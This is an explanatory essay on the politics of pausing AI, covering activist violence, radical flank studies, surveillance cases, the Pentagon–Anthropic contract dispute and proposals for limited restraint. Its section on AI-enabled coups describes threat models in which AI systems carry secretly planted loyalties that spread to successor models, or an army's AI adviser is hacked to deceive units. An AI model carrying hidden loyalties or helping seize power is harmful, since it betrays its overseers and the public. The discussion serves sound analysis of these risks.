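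Other movements show that beliefs about enormous harm seldom lead to killing, but sometimes do. Opponents of abortion who thought they were preventing murder have killed at least eleven people in the United States since 1993, while millions who shared their belief hurt nobody. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without producing the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because blame for climate change is spread across whole economies and the damage builds up over decades. Someone frightened of AI can name half a dozen chief executives and may think that only a few years remain, which makes elections and lawsuits seem slow.

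Campaigners reply that warning of a danger is not incitement. American law defines incitement as speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and a book that argues for a treaty falls far short of that definition. The heads of AI companies have issued similar warnings, and Sun notes that a popular anti-AI video by Bernie Sanders consists largely of clips of executives speaking. Sun does not blame writing about AI safety for the attacks of 2026, but she thinks people should have expected violence to result, especially from the more inflammatory rhetoric.

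A campaign can choose how to talk about people and what to do about them, even though it cannot honestly soften a forecast it believes. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

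### Allies who want something else

In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Most members of a mass movement would therefore care more about jobs, children, surveillance or electricity bills. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks these worries share one cause, which is that unaccountable billionaires are gathering too much power. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also proposes concentrated power as common ground, and recommends that campaigners go to town halls, unions and churches.

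Leicht thinks the bigger concerns would crowd out the movement's original one. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will ignore the worries of anyone who stays out of politics. Both are describing ordinary democratic politics. If a movement founded to prevent extinction ends up winning better unemployment insurance instead, its founders have failed, but nobody has lost the vote or any other right. The capture of a movement threatens democracy only if the faction that takes over wants to take rights away.

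Possible allies can have very different aims, as NatCon shows. Senator Josh Hawley told the conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", according to extracts his office published as *ICYMI* (2025). Transhumanism is the idea of using technology to overcome human limits. Hawley warned of mass unemployment and of chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children, and called for technical standards and perhaps age checks. Neither measure would pause the training of frontier models. Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative suggested an alliance with labour unions. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, said he didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Miller complained that the industry was secular, liberal and globalist.

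Some of this hostility predates the current alarm about AI. According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), arguments about technology at earlier NatCon conferences concerned censorship, economic concentration and American culture. The American Conservative argued that transhumanism is a fringe notion, and that conservatives have struggled to find an ideological enemy to replace communism. If so, AI may be filling that role for now, and something else could replace it later.

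People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether to rely on such allies. In the discussion under *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, one commenter predicted that much of the anger at AI would vanish if a company built a model that promoted conservative views, or if Trump decided that AI was good. Miller asked how many of Trump's supporters the commenter had talked to about AI. Miller is not a typical Trump supporter, because he belonged to the AI safety community long before the conference. Many nationalists would also resist the international inspectors and cooperation with China that MIRI's treaty needs.

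This does not make the NatCon speakers extremists. Hawley and Toscano were doing ordinary politics, and even Miller, who talked of traitors, wanted laws, treaties and ostracism. Allies can also succeed together without sharing a goal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after populist conservatives including Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had fought the ban. Leicht thinks the opposition worked because it looked spontaneous, and that officials would have dismissed it if safety donors had organised it. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are probably harder to capture, because their members know exactly what they joined for.

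*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* takes the opposite view and argues that ideological discomfort is essential to a broad coalition. Its example is the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The example is weak support for this view. Putin stayed in power, and in 2021 Amnesty International briefly stopped calling Navalny a prisoner of conscience because of his past nationalist remarks.

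### When a politician adopts the cause

Sun writes that "because AI" has become the new "because China". Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so politicians can present almost any policy they already wanted as a response to it. Sanders can cite AI as a reason for public health insurance, which would be an ordinary law, while the Pentagon can cite it as a reason for control over private companies, which would give the executive more power.

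In a more dangerous version, a candidate might win by promising to freeze AI. The movement never agreed on what a freeze means, so the new leader decides, and supporters judge the result mainly by how harshly it treats the AI companies. The leader takes emergency powers over the laboratories, then uses them against newspapers or rival parties that supposedly serve the companies. Supporters who have learned to see the companies as evil may not object.

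Leaders have taken over popular causes many times, including some revolutions. AI changes what they stand to gain, because a government that takes control of the laboratories to stop them also gets their existing models, which could help it watch its opponents unless the law forbids that use. But a leader who could get all this past the courts and the legislature could probably find another pretext. The risk therefore depends more on the strength of a country's institutions than on the size of its movement against AI.

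### Waiting for a crisis

Some philosophers have proposed using a crisis to win a ban. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and use them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it may be wrong to let people come to harm for this purpose, and that a suitable accident may never occur. They would rather use mass unemployment. If AI replaced many workers quickly, they would see their common cause, and unions in many countries could demand a ban together. Slow automation would not have this effect, because governments could calm people with small concessions and workers might blame themselves.

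Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that campaigners might, for now, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as universal basic income. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They admit the strategy is ethically dubious and that sudden unemployment might produce "a fascist or authoritarian backlash". They want enough disruption to alarm workers without causing chaos or authoritarian rule, and think this balance may not be hard to find, because businesses have adopted AI slowly so far.

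That seems much too confident. No campaign can control how many people lose their jobs, or whom they will blame. The plan might also depend on secrecy, because one group would have to speed up automation while another courted the workers it hurt. And the ban would come when frightened voters are most willing to accept sweeping powers and legislatures have the least time to examine them.

The temptation to let things get worse is much older than AI. Socialists, for example, have long argued about whether to oppose reforms that make capitalism more bearable. But the best-known proposals for restraining AI are meant to keep things from getting worse. The construction freeze that Sanders wants would slow automation.

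### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

A few followers of a movement may turn violent even if its leaders stay peaceful. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, uses the term for the ways radicals help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of moderates. In earlier research on the American civil rights movement, he found that outside donors gave more to moderate black organisations as militant ones grew in the 1960s.

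Experiments offer some support for this. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the movement used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

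Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave participants invented newspaper articles about two environmental groups. In some articles both groups were peaceful, in others both were violent, and in the rest a peaceful main group appeared beside a smaller violent one. In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read about a protest over university catering in which the violent group harassed people and injured a security guard. Participants were more willing to donate to or join the peaceful group when the violent one was present. In the second experiment, with 455 Americans and a protest against fracking, the main effect was that the violent group lost support compared with the peaceful one. Participants who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

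Other experiments show that extreme tactics can harm the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property made people identify less with the movement and support its cause less. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff later published a version of this research as *The Activist's Dilemma*. The dilemma is that the tactics that attract publicity also drive supporters away. The two sets of results are compatible, because moderates can gain when people see them as a separate group, even as the movement as a whole loses.

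Evidence from real protests is just as mixed, as the studies that Dasch and colleagues review show:

| Protest | What researchers looked at | Effect of radical or violent action |
|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Conservatives' support for the protesters' main policy goals | Higher where violent and peaceful protests both took place nearby |
| A radical campaign against fossil fuels | How the media framed the climate debate | Favourable to the movement |
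| US protests against racism, 1960s | Public debate and white voters | Debate shifted to "social control", and more white people voted Republican |
| Environmental sabotage | Green Party vote nearby | Lower |
| Anti-austerity protests in Barcelona | Support for the movement after a riot | Lower |

Nonviolent disruption may carry less risk. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's orbital motorway. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protests suggest that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

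AI safety groups are badly placed to benefit from this effect. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but doubts that it would here, because the groups share donors and few people know the field. The experiments also involved much milder violence than a firebomb at an executive's home.

All these studies measure whether a movement succeeds, not whether it endangers democracy. A movement that loses support through violence is also less likely to take power. The greater danger may come from the reaction to that violence. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the 1960s moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. That was probably enough to decide the presidential election, which Richard Nixon won on a promise of law and order.

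### Can organisers channel the anger?

Organisers argue that people are already angry about AI and that somebody has to give that anger a peaceful outlet. After the attacks of April 2026, many social media users cheered, while AI safety groups condemned the violence. Transformer suggests that the attacks and the reaction to them may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a coalition that could turn their fear into political action. On this view, Leicht's advice would leave the angriest people to organise themselves. But he objects to donors and policy groups deliberately building a movement, not to citizens organising on their own.

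Research on civil resistance supports the case for nonviolence. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Those campaigns sought to overthrow governments or end occupations, so the figures may not apply to a campaign for a treaty, but a movement that wants to persuade legislators has even less to gain from frightening people.

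An organised movement can also police itself to some extent. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. In 2025, someone said to be a senior member of another group, Stop AI, allegedly threatened OpenAI's offices. Both groups condemned violence, and one safety advocate personally warned the companies' security teams. Angry people with no connection to any group have no fellow members to raise the alarm. Membership does not guarantee restraint, however, since the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house had posted in PauseAI's online forum. Transformer notes that a movement inevitably loses control over individuals as it broadens its appeal.

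Rules against violence do little to stop someone from taking over a movement for their own ends, and a larger movement is more tempting to take over. A movement has to protect itself by making specific demands. If it calls for a freeze and specifies which systems the freeze covers, when it expires and who can renew it, supporters would at least be able to tell when a leader had changed the terms.

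## The view that unrestrained AI is the greater threat to freedom

Many people who want to slow AI down accept that governments could abuse a halt, but they think the AI companies are building a much better tool for tyrants than any chip inspectorate could be. They point out that no ruler can govern alone. Rulers need soldiers to disperse crowds, officials to keep records, and workers to produce something to tax. If enough of them refuse, the government falls. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they were relying on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

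This check is unreliable. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other commanders led their troops in. Refusal works only when many people refuse at once, so a ruler could defeat it by replacing only some of the soldiers with machines that always obey.

### How a coup with AI might work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out this danger in detail. Forethought considers AI that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. This was far beyond anything that existed in 2025, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

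Such AI would make coups easier in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a system that appears to serve the army but is secretly loyal to, say, the head of the company that made it. Or a handful of people could have far more powerful AI than everyone else and use it to outmanoeuvre them. Each of these makes the others more likely. For example, a chief executive with sole control of the best research AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors.

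| Route to power | How it works | Main remedies Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military robots obey the head of state even when an order is illegal | Divide command among several people and train the systems to follow the law |
| Secret loyalty | An AI company's head plants a loyalty that spreads to military systems | Independent audits, and more than one supplier |
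| Hacking | A small group with superior hacking AI disables some military systems and takes over others | Use the best hacking AI to secure critical systems first |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories make an army of drones before anyone notices | Government oversight of AI weapons research |
| Takeover from office | An elected leader uses AI for propaganda, legal strategy and spying on opponents | Ban partisan uses of government AI and give other parties access to it |
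| Conventional military coup | Officers hack the army's AI adviser so that it tells every unit the coup has already won | More than one supplier, and secure systems |

Takeover from office seems the most plausible of these in the near term, because it needs no robot army. Governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour could let a leader investigate every opponent's taxes while leaving allies alone. Even a military coup might need only partial automation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

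This view rests on scenarios, most of which require several safeguards to fail together. Forethought calls the risk alarmingly high but gives no probability, and it thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. The leading developers have only short leads over their rivals, which makes it harder for one group to gain exclusive access to the best AI. That protection may not last, because once AI can do most AI research by itself, a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability.

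Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place before AI can give a coup much help. It does not call for a pause, but this point about timing supports slowing down. Armies would have to rewrite their command rules, and auditors would have to learn how to detect secret loyalties, which nobody can yet do reliably. An extra year or two would help with both. But Forethought warns against merging AI development into a single national project, because outsiders would find it hard to check and the government would depend on one supplier. A pause that shut down the companies and moved their work into a state laboratory would create both problems.

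### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their leverage gradually. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. Some oil-rich governments need little tax from their citizens, so they have little reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies everywhere would have the same reason to neglect people. They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards.

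Political scientists disagree about how strong this curse is. Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil leads to dictatorship in the long run. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one. If that is the right comparison, the outcome depends heavily on how strong democratic institutions are when AI starts to replace workers, which is a reason to allow more time to prepare. Drago and Laine would prefer to spread AI widely so that ordinary people remain economically useful, and they are wary of any plan that puts a few people in charge of it.

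Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system rebelling or anyone seizing power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. An organisation that replaces people with AI gains an advantage, so others copy it, although nobody wants the overall result. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker worker protections. People might legally keep their votes and property but be unable to influence any institution.

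One objection is that people without jobs can still have political power. Pensioners produce little, yet politicians in rich democracies compete hard for their votes. But pensioners' influence depends on honest elections and on officials who obey the results. The people who count the votes and carry out the results are also workers, and governments could replace them with AI too. The argument that losing jobs would leave people powerless is therefore more convincing for countries where the courts and electoral commissions are already weak.

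In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) adds that authoritarian states would be just as vulnerable. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that no government can hold to account, because it cannot intend anything and does not respond to punishment. This seems overstated for present systems, because the companies that build them still have owners, contracts and offices. In 2026, American judges had no trouble applying an ordinary procurement law to how one company trained its model.

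### Repression with simple AI

Governments don't need superhuman AI to repress people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries and traces how each was conceived, bought, tested and supervised.

Moscow's Sfera system lets metro passengers pay by facial recognition. By 2022 the authorities had also used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and many former protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of public holidays, before they had done anything. In Xinjiang, Chinese officials combine medical, biometric, location and second-hand car records to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The cameras use advanced AI, but detainees are chosen by simple rules. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender, which had an error rate of about 10 per cent, to recommend people as targets. The army said analysts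 verified each target, but investigative reporters found that some spent 20 seconds checking that the person was male.

Democracies have similar problems at home. The American company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police officers must record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague to audit. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI need not be highly capable to support authoritarian practices. Much of the harm came from linking databases that officials had built for other purposes, and from failing to enforce safeguards.

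Their study can't show how often AI has this effect. It covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information was available, and they looked for features that help authoritarians, leaving features that restrain them for later research. One case shows that restraint can work. Amsterdam built a system to detect welfare fraud but scrapped it after tests showed that it wrongly flagged more applicants of foreign nationality and did worse than the existing process.

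### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

In February 2026 Anthropic refused an instruction from its government, as a reluctant officer might. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first to run frontier models on its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were pressing four leading AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and intelligence collection. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It later told a court that it had agreed to drop all its other restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

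Anthropic was willing to help with war and spying. Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work and accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It also said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. Amodei objected that current AI was too unreliable to control them, and he had offered to help improve it.

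The Pentagon did not ask for mass surveillance. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for that or for weapons that operate without human involvement (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*; Security Management). He called the request to use AI for all lawful purposes simple common sense.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. But American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei warned that AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. Much of what he feared would therefore be possible even if the Pentagon kept a promise to obey the law. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance, but that was only its current policy,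 which a later defence secretary could change.

Officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that its model, Claude, was essential to it. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. AP described the law behind this move as intended to counter foreign threats, and its use against an American company as unprecedented. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the label affected customers only where they used Claude directly in their contracts with the department.

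The government had made the two designations under separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks met that description. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute,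 not the company's public views on safety. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now do the same to any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

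The dispute is a discouraging test of Forethought's remedies. Forethought wanted AI companies to limit what governments could do with their models through contract terms, partly because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. If the ruling stands, a company that trains a model to refuse domestic surveillance will risk the same treatment. Forethought also wanted governments to buy from several suppliers to protect against secret loyalties, but having several suppliers makes it easier for a government to drop the one that refuses.

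The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army cannot rely on software whose maker might disable it in a war. Forethought itself lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Nothing in the dispute shows that anyone was planning one, and the company was able to sue and won one of its two cases. The dispute is also weak evidence for a pause, because Claude already existed and a halt on training new models would have left the Pentagon free to make the same demand. Congress could address Amodei's main worry more directly by requiring a warrant before agencies buy personal records.

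### Automation and radical voting

Someone who fears that a campaign against AI will radicalise voters also has to consider what happens to those voters if AI takes their jobs. The best evidence comes from industrial robots.

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen studied the 2016 American presidential election in *Political Machinery* (2018). They estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed. Donald Trump did better in the more exposed areas, even after they allowed for other explanations such as imports and offshoring. Their calculations suggest that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

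Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so any of many small influences could have decided the result. The study also compares places rather than individual people, so it can't show whether workers who lost their jobs to robots changed their votes or whether their neighbours did.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig tried to solve this problem in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), which covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to automation, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. They therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots were introduced. They combined this with how easy those jobs were to automate and how fast the country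 was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalisation. An earlier version of the research also found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less influence over politics.

Neither study shows automation leading to authoritarian rule. Voting for Trump or for a radical-right party is an ordinary democratic act, and these parties vary widely in how they treat their opponents' rights. Some technologies have had the opposite effect on voters. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 as their industries invested in computers. Workers with middle or high levels of education gained financially, and those who gained became more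 content with the existing political system and more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the governing party.

Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. Chatbots are too recent for a study covering as many elections as the European one. And while robots mostly replaced factory workers, AI that writes and programs threatens many of the educated workers who did well out of computers. If it replaces them, a group that has helped to stabilise politics could turn against the system. They might also move to the left instead of the radical right, or blame the AI companies, which would strengthen AI populism without any organised campaign. The robot studies don't show how likely any of this is, but they do undermine the assumption that politics will stay calm if campaigners keep quiet.

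A pause would delay only some of this pressure. Businesses are still working out how to use existing models, so some jobs would disappear even if nobody trained another one.

### Could a pause make things worse?

People can accept all these dangers and still think a pause is the wrong response. A halt on training frontier models would not shut down the surveillance cameras already running in Moscow or Xinjiang, and even MIRI's strict draft treaty would leave existing AI in use. Supporters can reply that a pause was never meant to solve that problem, and that it would at least delay the point when governments no longer need human police. But anyone whose main worry is surveillance would do better to campaign for limits on what data governments may collect.

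A more serious danger is that lawmakers would exempt the armed forces from a pause, as Bostrom feared. If Forethought is right about how coups might happen, a pause with that exemption would probably be worse than no pause, because the people who already command soldiers would have the best AI and few outside experts could check it for hidden loyalties. A department that fought so hard over two contract terms seems very unlikely to accept a ban on its own research.

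If the United States paused alone, it could also soon lose its lead to China, an authoritarian state. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress could make one country so dominant that whoever controlled it could control much of the world. If so, people in democracies would have good reason to fear a Chinese lead, and a long pause by the United States alone would be reckless.

But racing ahead does not remove the danger. Forethought expects competition, among other pressures, to make armies deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has tested them properly. If the leading country could dominate the world, a coup in Washington would also affect people far beyond America. A faster race might therefore protect Americans from a foreign dictator while making a domestic one more likely. The United States and China could avoid this trade-off by pausing together, but they would need the inspectors whom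 Barnett and Belrose distrust.

### When both choices threaten freedom

If unrestrained AI and a halt both raise the risk of tyranny, the two risks have to be compared, including how hard each kind of tyranny would be to overthrow. A police state that enforced a genuine ban on advanced AI would depend on human officers, inspectors and informers, who could strike, leak secrets or change sides. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not have that weakness, so a tyranny that grew out of a halt would probably be easier to overthrow, although it could still last for decades.

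This advantage disappears if the enforcers exempt themselves. A government that banned advanced AI for everyone else but kept it for its own security services would have the surveillance powers that worry critics of a halt, as well as the technology that critics of AI fear. Nobody outside the government would have comparable technology. Whether a pause binds the state may therefore matter more for freedom than how long it lasts.

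A pause protects freedom only if governments use the time to change rules such as who commands military AI and what data their agencies may buy. Otherwise, the same danger arrives later. People who expect legislatures to act have good reason to want a pause, while those who think the present government is most likely to abuse AI may prefer to spread powerful AI quickly among many people, so that no one group has much more than the others. But that would also let many more people use AI for hacking and weapons design. Forethought's compromise is to share most AI abilities widely and give several independent bodies, including legislators and outside auditors, some access to the dangerous ones or oversight of them.

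## The view that the power to slow AI must itself be limited

People who fear both a reckless AI race and a police state can ask for a power to slow AI that comes with limits on whoever holds it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic, which any such power would slow, but he writes only for himself. He wants governments and companies to work now on the ability to slow AI, and to use it when the evidence calls for it. He also wants advocates to admit that some kinds of restraint would do more harm than good.

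Carlsmith assumes that humans could lose control of AI. He thinks people who accept that only a slowdown would save humanity in some realistic scenarios, but still rule one out, are planning to die in those scenarios. He also counts the harm from waiting, since about 0.75 per cent of people die each year and he puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a further year of delay must cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks safety research could keep achieving that for years, though maybe not for decades.

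He therefore rejects a halt that lasts until somebody proves AI safe. He would rather have developers show, at each new level of ability, that the next one is safe enough to build. Whoever runs such a scheme must be able to approve development as well as block it, and approval is harder to organise between rival countries.

### Why he trusts national regulators more

Carlsmith thinks an AI regulator could work like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any. A company would submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that its next system will not cause a catastrophe, and officials with no stake in the AI race would approve or refuse it. Companies could keep competing and keep their methods secret from each other, and the regulator would never control a powerful AI itself. Officials could still abuse the power to refuse, but governments already have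 that power over medicines, banks and nuclear reactors. Carlsmith is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, though less so than about international regulation.

The United States and China have no neutral official between them. A safety case for a frontier model might reveal the methods behind the model's performance, and the United States would expect an international body with Chinese staff to pass those methods to Beijing. If China also ran a secret programme, every American safety case would speed it up. The two countries could share all their methods, but then the leader would give up its lead and AI development would move towards a single joint project. They could stop development with no procedure for restarting it. Or one country could use its own AI to gain enough military power to impose the rules on everyone else. Under the joint project or the dominant country, the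 same body would both build AI and forbid others from building it.

Carlsmith thinks rivals can still reach an agreement. He imagines a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You should then rush if you expect your rival to rush, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing raises your own risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Persuading a rival that you will hold back can therefore lead it to hold back too. This fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush anyway.

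A rival also needs to believe that the winner will leave it alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if American AI seems to threaten their survival. They consider how the United States could show that it would not use AI that way. Limits that other countries can verify would therefore serve American security as well as civil liberty.

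### How restraint could do net harm

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A slowdown might merge AI development into one project, or rely on one country's military supremacy. He finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary", much more so than controls on chips. He accepts that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, and doesn't try to settle which effect is bigger. But he points out that the distribution of power can easily get worse with time, while knowledge about AI safety seldom does. A pause that helps safety researchers could therefore still be bad for democracy.

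His second worry is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, either by regulating only themselves or by signing a treaty that gives those states time to catch up. He thinks people in AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this. *Astral Codex Ten*'s *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers some reassurance. It describes a Chinese strategy of accepting weaker models for about ten years and focusing on applications while the country catches up in chipmaking. If that is right, a slowdown of a year or two would do little to reduce the American lead, but a ten-year slowdown could eliminate the lead in chips entirely.

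Carlsmith also briefly mentions that clumsy restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) defines a backlash as mobilisation against a policy that weakens the policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to last. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours technologies that spread power. In *d/acc* (2025), he gives the example of coercive Covid measures, which he thinks caused a political reaction that may continue for decades. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Moral responsibility for backlash*, asks whether people who foresee a backlash should moderate their demands. For AI, they fairly clearly should when a rule would add little safety. Restricting hobbyists, for example, would make many enemies, while the most dangerous training for now takes place in a few large companies.

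Carlsmith concludes that these costs could outweigh the benefits of every available kind of restraint, even if AI still poses a significant risk. To reduce the danger of abuse, he suggests sunset clauses, several independent overseers and transparency, though each has weaknesses.

### An end date

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. It most directly answers Barnett's worry, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, about restrictions with no fixed expiry date. It also forces legislators to revisit numerical thresholds that go out of date. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train. By January 2025, Buterin could point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model roughly as good as the best then available, which was trained for $6 million.

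Legislatures often renew temporary laws out of habit. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it kept extending the others until they lapsed in 2020. An end date is even weaker if the executive can extend the power alone. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

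Renewing a pause should therefore require a new vote in the legislature, not a certificate from the agency that enforces it. This creates the opposite risk, that a determined minority blocks renewal while the danger is real. Companies might also stockpile chips and wait for the pause to expire.

### Several overseers

One body could set the rules, a second inspect and a third hear complaints. This protects nobody if the same president appoints and can dismiss all their members.

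Plan A would divide control between the United States and China without a neutral third party. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes it in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026. The group recommends that the two countries agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Scott Alexander defends the plan's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Under these rules, both countries would know where the chips are, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt their work at any time.

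Each country would then have its own switch, so neither would have to trust an official from the other. But in a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could use its switch as a weapon and shut down American data centres, and Washington could do the same to China's. That threat might deter both, or it might persuade each to strike first.

### Openness

Under Plan A, data centres would publish the size of their training runs, and companies would publish the research behind their models. Any company with the same compute could then build a comparable system. Plan A projects that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute by 2035. *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes this kind of openness because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

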